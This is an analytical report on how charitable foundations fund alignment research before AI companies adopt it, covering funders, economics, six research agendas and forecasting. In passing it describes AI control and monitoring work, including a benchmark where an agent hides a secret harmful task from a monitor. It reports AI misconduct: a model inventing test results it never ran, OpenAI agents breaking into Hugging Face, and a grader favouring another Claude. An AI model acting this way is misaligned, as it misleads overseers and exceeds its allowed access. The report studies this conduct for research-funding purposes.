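# Philanthropic funding of alignment research before AI companies adopt it

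## How charitable money, AI companies and alignment research fit together

Some charitable foundations fund alignment research that no AI company will yet pay for, expecting companies to take it over once it proves useful or profitable. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. These foundations hope that safety methods will come into use earlier, or in a better form, than they would have without the grants.

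In this report, "AI companies" means frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. A frontier developer adopts a method when it regularly uses it to train models, test them or decide whether to release them. Citing the method in a paper does not count as adoption. A handoff happens when a research agenda or organisation moves from grants to funding from company budgets, customers, investors or government.

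Funders tend to think in terms of agendas, which are lines of research with a shared method and goal. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Debate researchers have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, hoping that the judge will reach a better verdict than he or she could alone. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developer, and they design monitoring and restrictions that would prevent harm even so. Funders attach money directly to lists of such agendas. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed research areas with roughly $40 million available over five months, for anything from credits to run experiments on commercial models to seed money for a new organisation.

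### Who pays

The largest charitable funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Technical safety research accounted for $157 million of the 2025 total, up from $46 million in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

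The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer large funder. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion and reported that the foundation would spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Its 2025 grants, totalling $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations. The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that his programme at the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but the programme covers defence against pathogens, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety.

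The table gives the largest charitable funders of AI safety, a field somewhat wider than alignment research.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 giving | 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mostly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $351M | Over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | Over $60M | About $350M (estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | None for AI safety (estimate) | About $250M (estimate) |
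| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process that the investor Jaan Tallinn finances | About $35M (estimate) | $20M to $40M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | About $30M (estimate) | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | About $20M (estimate) |

The unmarked figures come from the funders or their staff, and the marked ones are rough estimates. Longview's is double the growth its website showed over the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's is extrapolated from Zaremba's $130 million, so it probably overstates what will reach model safety. Some money may also be counted twice, because Longview recommends grants that other donors pay for. Plans also change quickly. In his March 2026 letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, cautioned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that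 year, but in August alone it committed $352 million to AI safety and security. Even allowing generously for error, Coefficient gave more than twice as much to the field in 2025 as all the other funders in the table combined, so its opinion of an agenda can decide whether anyone works on it.

Governments spend much less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* put the fund at more than £27 million, OpenAI's contribution included, with typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Coefficient's largest single safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, is more than four times the size of that entire fund. In the United States, federal agencies have shown little appetite for alignment research,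 according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses.)

Much alignment research now happens inside AI companies, partly because universities cannot afford the computing power that frontier models require. Zaremba describes the companies' investment in model safety as substantial, though he gives no figure. They also pay outsiders. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a programme that offers money, mentorship and computing power to researchers who typically publish what they find. It also lists related schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, many of them not explicitly labelled as alignment. Since companies do fund alignment research, the philanthropic strategy depends on the narrower claim that at any given time there are promising agendas for which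 no company will pay. OpenAI came close to granting this when it explained its gift to the Alignment Project, saying that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation’s roadmap."

Charitable money and company money also share a source. Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that the couple moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. The journalist Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Anthropic has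 since listed, as the grantmaker Austin Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI valuations. If he is right, a crash in those valuations would shrink the charities' budgets around the same time that the companies cut their own, and a research agenda moving from charitable to company funding could lose both.

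### Why companies wait

Around 1960, economists thinking about industrial laboratories explained why a profitable firm may decline to pay for worthwhile research. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, Richard Nelson (1959) compared the value of basic research to society with its value to the firm that pays for it. The firm counts only the gains it can capture. Basic results leak to competitors and often prove useful in businesses the firm is not in, so the research is worth less to the firm than to society, and the firm does less of it than society would want.

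Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Research is risky, and a firm cannot easily insure against failure because an insurer has trouble telling bad luck from lack of effort. A discovery costs the same to make whether one firm uses it or fifty do, so any price that rewards the discoverer also keeps some users away. Information is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge its value before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. Both papers appear in the anthology *The Economics of Science and Innovation* (Edward Elgar).

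Early alignment research fits the description well. Its results are hard to keep private because researchers post preprints, change employers and talk to each other. According to Transformer, almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at a frontier developer. The payoff is distant and uncertain because many agendas deal with failures that researchers expect only from more capable models, and that may never happen. Customers want a model that writes working code today, and few ask for proof that its successor will not deceive its overseers. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that the company once had room for research with no commercial application, and that avoiding commercial pressure is probably harder now.

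Suppose that a safety method costs $10 million to develop and has a one in four chance of working. If it works, five developers each gain $20 million from it five years later. A single developer's expected gain is $5 million, even before discounting for the wait, so it declines to fund the research. The expected gain for all five is $25 million, worth about $15.5 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, which is more than the research costs. They could split the bill, but each does better if the other four pay. This calculation also leaves out the benefits to people outside the AI companies. When a badly aligned model harms people who never bought it, the developer bears only part of the loss, so it undervalues prevention even if it can keep the method secret. Tuna also argues that competing developers under pressure to advance quickly need some coordination to manage risks,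 and that philanthropy can help where society and its institutions fail to keep pace.

The chapter on research subsidies in the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, concedes several serious theoretical objections to public funding but concludes that the evidence still favours the general presumption that private firms underinvest in research. That presumption doesn't establish how large the gap is for a particular agenda in a particular year, and there are reasons to think that it is smaller for frontier developers than in the textbook case. They are few and large, so each captures a bigger share of the benefit than a small firm among hundreds would. They have also become more secretive. Transformer dates the change to around 2022, when companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish. A company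 that can keep a result to itself has more reason to pay for it, although nobody else then gains from the knowledge.

Where the gap does exist, outside money tends to support private research more than it displaces it. Drug companies develop virtually all modern medicines with private money, yet they rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes this point against Terence Kealey, a critic of government science funding. Nelson, Arrow and their successors mostly expected the state to supply the outside money. Berger's case for charity, as he put it to Smith, is that government will not move as fast and that regulators could later hire the experts charities support now.

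### What can become of a funded agenda

Suppose that in 2026 a foundation gives a small team $5 million to build a monitor, a program that reads a coding agent's reasoning and flags attempts to tamper with tests.

A frontier developer might have built much the same monitor by 2028 anyway. In that case, the foundation's grant only saved the company engineering costs. A product subsidy is the part of a grant that pays for work a company would have paid for itself at about the same time.

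Suppose a grant leads a developer to adopt a monitor in 2028, when it would otherwise have waited until 2031. The developer might also adopt a version that outsiders have tested instead of a cruder one of its own. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant, and the speedup is the expected time by which the grant brings adoption forward, which is three years here. The strategy's only goal is to make adoption happen sooner or turn out better than it would have without the grant.

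Developers may also never use the monitor. The $5 million may still have been useful, since other researchers can learn from a failed method and a regulator may want a test that companies ignore, but it would not have achieved the strategy's goal.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a real grant, and evidence about one part of that question can be mistaken for a full answer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory known for its work on AI control, is an example. Berger told Smith that it clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and when OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the attack. Berger has a stake in this claim, since Coefficient helped to start Redwood and recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Even if he is right, his claim covers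 only whether Redwood would exist. One investigation after an incident doesn't show that OpenAI regularly uses Redwood's work in training, testing or release decisions, or when OpenAI would have developed similar methods by itself.

People also carry agendas into companies, which makes the effect of a grant still harder to trace. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the training programme that became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). The grant was $250,000, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and according to Coefficient Giving's letter, they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Some of them would presumably have taken such jobs without the programme, but nobody knows how many.

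Interpretability shows that an agenda's prospects can remain uncertain even after it becomes popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area. Developers may still use the methods despite DeepMind's partial retreat.

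Sceptics of the strategy raise two main objections. First, charities may subsidise product research that very rich companies would have done anyway, so a funder needs a way to identify such work before awarding a grant. Second, a handful of like-minded funders may misjudge which research agendas the companies will want and leave better ones without support.

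## Forecasting which research agendas AI companies will adopt

A funder who follows this strategy has to guess which agendas companies will eventually adopt. Enough time has passed to see how such guesses turned out for several agendas from the past decade.

### Six agendas and where they stand in 2026

The sample is small and hand-picked. All six agendas were prominent enough to leave a written record, so it misses those that were dropped with little notice. It also omits tests for dangerous capabilities and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate higher. Both have their own sections. The evidence leans towards Anthropic, which publishes long reports, called system cards, on its new models.

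Interpretability has the clearest record of adoption, and companies did much of the early work themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classifies 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen dealt with mechanistic interpretability, twelve of them from Anthropic. Charities supported work outside the companies. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a grantmaker's appeal to donors, lists interpretability on small models among the areas that companies neglect. It also claims that companies adopted some methods from nonprofits and universities, but gives no examples.

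The simplest interpretability tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to spot one thing, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. The model computes these anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the basic version in 2016. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The best probes did about as well as a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe handled the clear cases and passed the doubtful 8 percent to a language model, the pair made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones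 until the team redesigned them. Attackers who adapt to the defence still succeed about as often as before.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with interpretability methods" as practical tools. By September, it was routinely using such methods to test its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a procedure that the company had already used on Claude Opus 5. A tool called a natural language autoencoder turns the model's activations at a given word into a written explanation. A second AI system compares these explanations with what the model wrote, mostly in conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, and people review its findings.

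In one coding session, for example, the model claimed its new strategy for a browser game "wins decisively" in test runs. It had run no tests, and the explanations indicated it was inventing the result. Anthropic concluded that none of the findings pointed to a significant misalignment problem. This regular use in testing counts as adoption, but it is harder to tell whether any such finding has changed a decision to release a model.

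AI control is the best case for the strategy, because the idea took shape outside the companies. Researchers at Redwood, a nonprofit sustained by charitable funding, set it out in a paper in December 2023. Delaney and colleagues found no control papers from the three companies. By September 2026, Anthropic was using one of its models to monitor what its other models did inside the company. It also tested Mythos 5.1 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent must finish an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a second model noticing. Open Philanthropy's (2025) guide for applicants describes almost the same test, called a "control evaluation", in which one team tries to make a model commit sabotage while the other tries to get useful work out of the model and catch the sabotage. Still, Redwood's influence is hard to isolate. Delaney and colleagues point out that the best-known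 control protocol is technically close to older methods in which models helped people check other models' work, and Anthropic could have developed its practices from those.

Debate has fared worse, and no frontier developer appears to use it regularly in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in 2018, a year after Tuna and Moskovitz's gift to OpenAI's nonprofit. It is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. Another form, iterated distillation and amplification, has a person work with many copies of a trusted AI system, trains a stronger system to imitate the team, and repeats the process. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues judged both methods too undeveloped to help with deployed models. In 2025 Open Philanthropy was still inviting researchers to study whether debate works when one of the AI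 systems tries to cheat.

Developers do use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, but in a simpler way. Two Anthropic models tested whether Mythos 5.1 would misbehave, carrying out about 4,100 investigations in total from some 2,100 written instructions. They questioned the model rather than arguing against each other. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that such evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic has measured a related bias. Mythos 5.1 graded a bad transcript more leniently when told that another Claude had produced it, though only by 0.1 points out of 10.

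Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a machine play a game in which both score points when the person's preferences are met, but only the person knows those preferences. The machine therefore gains by watching, asking and accepting correction, and has less reason to seize control. The work has produced theory, but no frontier developer appears to train its models this way. Anthropic instead says its training aims for behaviour that matches values set out beforehand in a written constitution. Delaney and colleagues also saw a commercial obstacle, because a customer who wants an AI system to run a supply chain wants it to pursue a goal persistently, and some versions of this research would make it less persistent.

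Agent foundations tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation exactly, in the hope that engineers could then design safe systems from first principles. The main organisation working on it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit funded by donations. The work produced logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. MIRI has since moved away from the field, having grown, in words quoted by Delaney and colleagues, "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in time. The closest thing to agent foundations in Anthropic's testing is a score for how closely a model follows causal decision theory, one of several rival accounts of rational choice, but Anthropic credits that measure to a separate academic dataset.

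Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to design a biological weapon. Unlearning first drew interest as a privacy tool, because EU law gives people a right to have their data erased. More than a thousand teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new methods. In 2024 one method cut a model's score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions almost to chance, with little loss elsewhere. Methods did worse on harder tests, and Open Philanthropy's guide, citing three studies, concluded that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information. In the guide's preferred test, an attacker gets the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and some of the deleted facts, then tries to recover other deleted facts by any means.

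A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Delaney and colleagues expected this to work less well, because a model may infer missing facts from the remaining text and because removing too much could weaken it in general. Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among the "data cleaning and filtering methods" it used for Mythos 5.1, but that description would cover removing spam as well as removing virology. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, inferred that Anthropic had avoided training that earlier model on cyber tasks and predicted that the approach would not work for long. This outsider's inference doesn't establish that Anthropic removes dangerous knowledge from its data.

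AI companies may have a business reason for not widely adopting unlearning, which deletes dangerous knowledge from a model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which is for the general public, has extra safeguards that block dangerous uses. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos for vetted customers, who want the knowledge that unlearning would remove.

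Two of the six agendas, interpretability and AI control, are each used regularly by at least one frontier developer. Counting Anthropic's automated audits as a success for scalable oversight would make it three.

### Features that might have predicted the outcome

To help assess whether a forecaster could have predicted which agendas companies would adopt, the table marks each agenda on six features that plausibly make adoption more likely. The marks are rough judgments made with hindsight.

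| Agenda | Fixes a fault customers notice | Cheap to use | Works on current models | Needs access only companies have | Law or insurer asks for it | Champion inside a company | Adopted by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Partly | Probes only | Yes | Partly | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| AI control | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Debate | No | No | Not yet | No | No | Yes | No |
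| CIRL | No | No | No | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Agent foundations | No | Not applicable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unlearning | Privacy only | Yes | No | Partly | Privacy only | Unclear | No |

The agendas that companies have adopted all have methods that work on current models, and the others do not, but this helps a forecaster little because whether a method works can change quickly. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic located concepts such as deception and unsafe code inside a medium-sized model, and claimed only that the approach might plausibly become useful for safety. Two years later the company was using interpretability in its routine tests. A funder in 2024 would have needed to predict when the methods would start to work, which is most of the difficulty in forecasting adoption.

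Cost matters most when a company pays it on every user request. Kramár and colleagues estimated that checking all traffic with a comparably capable model could double serving costs, which made a nearly free probe attractive. Testing before release is a one-off expense, so Anthropic can afford thousands of long automated investigations. Reduced ability is also a drawback. According to Open Philanthropy's guide, adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail, tends to degrade the model's general abilities and generalises poorly to new attacks. Low cost is not enough if a method doesn't work, as with unlearning.

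Companies have an obvious motive to adopt research that fixes faults their paying customers notice. Google DeepMind's researchers penalised false alarms more heavily than missed attacks when they set their probes' thresholds, since an engineer with legitimate security work will complain if Gemini refuses to help. Yet Anthropic built a tool that describes a model's activations in English without any customer asking for one. Faults that customers notice therefore seem to make adoption more likely, but they don't seem essential to it.

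Whether research needs access that only companies have is a better guide to who will do it than to whether anyone will use it. Google DeepMind could test its probes on samples of real Gemini traffic, which an outside laboratory could not obtain. Outsiders can do both agent foundations research, which needs little more than a whiteboard, and control evaluations. Companies have not taken up agent foundations, but Anthropic now runs tests similar to control evaluations. Charities should still be wary of funding research that depends heavily on company access, because a company is likely to do it with or without a grant.

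Legal pressure on AI companies is real but not specific about methods. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which it brings in external evaluators. As Anthropic describes them, these rules require it to assess and reduce serious risks, which leaves it a good deal of freedom over how to do so. Unlearning had a legal right behind it, but companies still did not adopt it for handling dangerous knowledge. Law can also discourage research. Delaney and colleagues suggest that firms may avoid building deliberately misaligned models for study, because the results could prompt new regulation or help a plaintiff prove that the firm knew its product was unsafe. Insurers had no visible influence on any of the six agendas, so that part of the prediction remains untested.

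Champions inside companies seem to have less influence over which agendas their employers adopt than one might expect. Amodei, who helped to propose debate, now runs Anthropic. Anca Dragan, one of the four inventors of CIRL, later co-wrote Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. Their presence did not bring these methods into use. Interpretability had influential supporters at Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues wondered whether the heavy investment there reflected the company's particular values and history more than any general incentive. Champions may mainly help by keeping work on an agenda going until it starts to succeed.

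With six predictors and only six cases, some pattern was bound to appear by chance. The record doesn't support precise weights for the predictors, but it does support a modest rule of checking whether the method will work on the models companies are likely to be selling at the forecast date, and whether they could afford to run it.

### Few published forecasts exist

Old forecasts about safety methods, with dates and probabilities, would be better evidence than hindsight, but very few seem to exist.

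Delaney and colleagues came closest to forecasting which agendas companies will adopt. They asked how each line of safety research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. From the answers they predicted that companies would do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and that deliberately misaligned test models, interactions between AI systems, and alternatives to today's training methods would stay neglected without outside support. Anthropic's 2026 tests fit three of the four predicted increases. They cover control, honesty (whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure) and power-seeking (whether it tries to break out of its testing environment). The prediction about unlearning seems to have been wrong. But Delaney and colleagues forecast research effort, not adoption, and they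 gave no probabilities and no deadline beyond "the next few years", so another reader could score the same predictions differently.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has asked about company safety practices. In *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024), forecasters at one point put the chance of this happening before 2026 at 50 percent for Google DeepMind, 25 percent for Microsoft, 14 percent for Meta and 11 percent for xAI, with lower figures for thirteen other companies. Together, the percentages imply that forecasters expected between one and two of the seventeen companies to have their models evaluated. In *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*, 51 forecasters gave an 11 percent chance that every frontier laboratory would be working with another on safety or alignment research at the start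 of 2030. Neither question concerns a particular research method. Christiano did make a forecast about one method, debate, which proved wrong and which the section on RLHF discusses.

Forecasting platforms have more experience with questions about AI in general than with questions about which research agendas companies will adopt. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 AI questions on Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier study of 64 resolved questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected AI to progress faster than it did. If the same bias affects questions about safety methods, forecasters will tend to predict adoption too early.

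### Making a forecast that can be scored

A funder first has to define exactly what would count as adoption. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many old predictions with horizons of ten years or more were too vague to judge, and that the facts needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find. "Companies will take up debate" is also too vague. A better question, made up here as an example, is "By 31 December 2029, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind report in official documents on two successive models that it used debate between AI systems to train or test them?" It has a deadline, a list of companies and specific documents to check. It would miss secret use, which is a serious limitation now that companies publish less, but two people scoring it would probably agree on the answer.

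The next step is to estimate a base rate, the share of comparable past agendas that companies adopted. In the sample above, that share is two out of six, or 33 percent. The true rate lies between 13 and 66 percent with 90 percent confidence, if every possible rate was equally likely beforehand and the six are a random sample. A forecast for the next two years should start well below one for the next decade, since control went from its founding paper to regular use in under three years but probes took ten.

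The funder then asks several people separately for a probability, before they discuss it. The group should include engineers who would have to install the method and researchers with no stake in the grant. Independent forecasts are hard to get because, as Transformer reported, many researchers are friends or partners of company staff. Five forecasters who base their estimates on the same optimistic conversation provide little more information than one. The funder records the median and each person's reasons where nobody can edit them later.

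When the deadline arrives, the funder scores the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose a forecaster gives three agendas probabilities of 40, 20 and 70 percent, and companies adopt only the last. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.09, which average to a score of about 0.10. A forecaster who gave each agenda 30 percent would score about 0.22.

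A Brier score means little without the base rate. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency b, a forecaster who always answers b will score b × (1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.21 when 30 percent do. Forecasters show skill by scoring lower than this.

At least two charitable funders score their own forecasts. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. Its staff attach predictions to grant proposals and later mark them true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which staff had scored 743. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.217. About half the predictions had come true, so the staff did a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting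 50 percent every time. On questions about agendas with a 30 percent base rate, 0.217 would have been worse than the 0.21 from forecasting 30 percent every time.

Prieto also split the score into parts. Staff were well calibrated, meaning that events they called 40 percent likely happened roughly 40 percent of the time, except that only five of the eight predictions they made with more than 90 percent confidence came true. They were much weaker at resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that will happen and low ones to things that won't, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto reports a guess by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser that calibration probably takes little more than training and awareness of one's own ignorance, while resolution requires research. Staff spent only seconds or minutes on most of these forecasts. A funder choosing between agendas needs resolution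 above all, because it could be well calibrated by giving every agenda a 30 percent chance and still not know which to back.

Prieto also lists weaknesses in the data. The person who makes a prediction usually scores it, and 487 predictions were past their deadline with no score. Most of the published examples concern the grantee, such as whether it will hire staff or earn a renewal. One from the farm-animal programme is closer to the present problem because it also forecasts corporate behaviour. It predicted that a grantee would play a lead role in securing more than 20 new cage-free commitments by the end of 2019, and estimated how many hens would benefit if companies carried them out. The funder could write the same kind of forecast for interpretability, again distinguishing what companies pledge from what they do.

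GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends grants mostly in global health, made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and had results for 198 of them, according to its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Its researchers slightly underestimated the chances of unlikely events and slightly overestimated those of likely ones. Events to which they gave an average chance of 17 percent happened 25 percent of the time. The researchers and the organisations they funded were also often too optimistic about timelines. This record doesn't test forecasts about AI companies, but the lesson about timelines probably applies to them too.

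### What a good forecaster still gets wrong

Suppose, again for illustration, that companies will eventually adopt 30 of 100 agendas. A forecaster sorts the 100 into two piles, one for agendas that companies are expected to adopt and one for the rest. The forecaster correctly sorts 70 percent of the agendas that companies will adopt and 70 percent of those they won't.

| | Companies adopt | Companies do not adopt | Total |
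|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster picks it | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Forecaster rejects it | 9 | 49 | 58 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Companies adopt 21 of the 42 picks, or half. The forecaster is wrong at the same rate about agendas that companies will adopt and agendas they will ignore, but there are many more of the ignored ones, so they produce as many wrong picks as there are right ones. If companies adopted 10 percent of agendas, the forecaster would make 7 right picks and 27 wrong ones, a success rate of about one in five.

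Picking agendas that companies adopt half the time is still far better than choosing at random, but it makes a single large bet risky. Suppose a foundation has $20 million and each agenda needs $5 million for a fair trial. If the foundation spends everything on one agenda, there is an even chance that no company adopts it, unless the extra $15 million improves the odds. If it funds four, it can expect two adoptions, and the chance of none falls to one in sixteen, assuming the outcomes are independent.

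That last figure holds only if the four agendas succeed or fail independently, and they may not. Four methods that all depend on reading a model's written reasoning would fail together if future models stopped reasoning in readable text. To get the calculated protection, a funder has to spread its money across agendas that could fail for different reasons, which usually means consulting people who disagree with one another.

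A second opinion improves the odds in the same way if it is independent. If another forecaster with the same 70 percent record also picks an agenda, its chance of adoption rises from 50 to 70 percent. If the second forecaster copies the first, it stays at 50. The critics who worry that a few like-minded funders decide which agendas survive are partly worried about losing the information that independent judgments provide.

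Rejected agendas also deserve some funding. They include 9 of the 30 agendas that companies will adopt, and each has a 16 percent chance of adoption. Suppose one would do four times as much good as a typical pick if adopted, at the same cost. Its expected value would be higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.5 for the pick, which has a 50 percent chance of adoption. Debate may be such an agenda, because it is meant for models whose work people can no longer check, and today's methods could fail on those models.

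Coefficient Giving's own history suggests spreading grants across areas. In 2014, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it planned to choose by the end of 2016 a few areas of science to specialise in. *Update on Investigating Neglected Goals in Biological Research* describes how staff listed about 40 areas of biology and selected some 15 for closer attention. The investigations took longer than planned and didn't justify a choice, and staff struggled to tell which advances were realistic and when they might happen. So the funder dropped the plan and told its scientific advisers to look for outstanding grants across about a dozen areas, though it said it didn't know whether specialising would have worked better.

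Its 2025 guide for AI safety researchers covers 21 research areas, stars the ones the funder most wants to support, and warns applicants that the bar is high in others. The guide stars AI control and lists unlearning without a star, as an invitation to find a method that works.

Those biology investigations also did not establish how much of the most important work would have happened without the funder's money. A forecast that AI companies will adopt a research agenda likewise doesn't show how much of that research would have happened without philanthropic funding.

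## Estimating how much sooner a grant brings adoption

A funder can estimate a grant's speedup by subtracting the expected adoption date with the grant from the expected date without it. Anyone can check later when a company adopted a funded method. The date without the grant is harder to estimate, because other researchers might have done the work with other funding, or the company might have done it itself. Once the funded team publishes, those people usually move on to something else, and the evidence of what they would have done is lost.

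A grant's effect can sensibly be measured in time. Someone will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so extra money mainly brings the solution forward, as Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) argued in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. His example of an exception is a cipher that protects a single message, because solving it late is worthless. Another exception may be a safety method that companies need before they release a particular model.

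### The simplest model

If adoption is equally likely in any month, however long the wait has already lasted, and its rate is *a* per year, the average wait is 1/*a* years. A rate of 0.25 means an average wait of four years. If a grant pays for a team that adds its own rate, *b*, the average wait falls to 1/(*a* + *b*) years.

Speedup = 1/a − 1/(a + b)

If a and b are both 0.25, the speedup is 4 − 2 = 2 years. In a busier field, where other people would bring about adoption at a rate of 0.5, the same team would bring adoption forward by only eight months. If there is a deadline, the funder can compare the chances of adoption by then, with and without the grant, instead of comparing dates. With a and b at 0.25, the grant raises the chance of adoption within three years from 53 to 78 percent.

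The formula overstates the effect of short grants because it assumes the team works until somebody succeeds. If the money runs out after two years and the team disbands, the speedup falls from two years to about 1.3. A larger grant also doesn't necessarily raise b in proportion to its size. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a nationally representative sample of academics how hypothetical grants would change their research. Larger and longer grants made them slightly less concerned with speed.

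Cotton-Barratt estimates the speedup from spending instead of rates. If everyone else will spend R dollars on a problem in the year when the solution is due, one extra dollar now brings the solution forward by 1/R years. A $5 million grant to an agenda that otherwise gets $5 million a year therefore brings its solution forward by a year. If the $157 million that Coefficient Giving put into technical safety research in 2025 had all gone to one problem, another $5 million would have brought the solution forward by twelve days. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt estimated $22 of benefit per extra dollar, assuming that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is an even chance of success before total spending reaches a hundred times its current level.

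He thought his modelling assumptions would usually make the answer wrong by no more than a factor of two or three. He assumed that other funders do not react to the extra money, which is doubtful in alignment research, where smaller funders may follow Coefficient's choices or deliberately avoid them. He also assumed that money can always buy more research, but in a small field a new grant may only pay for hiring someone away from a similar project.

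### When companies would do the work anyway

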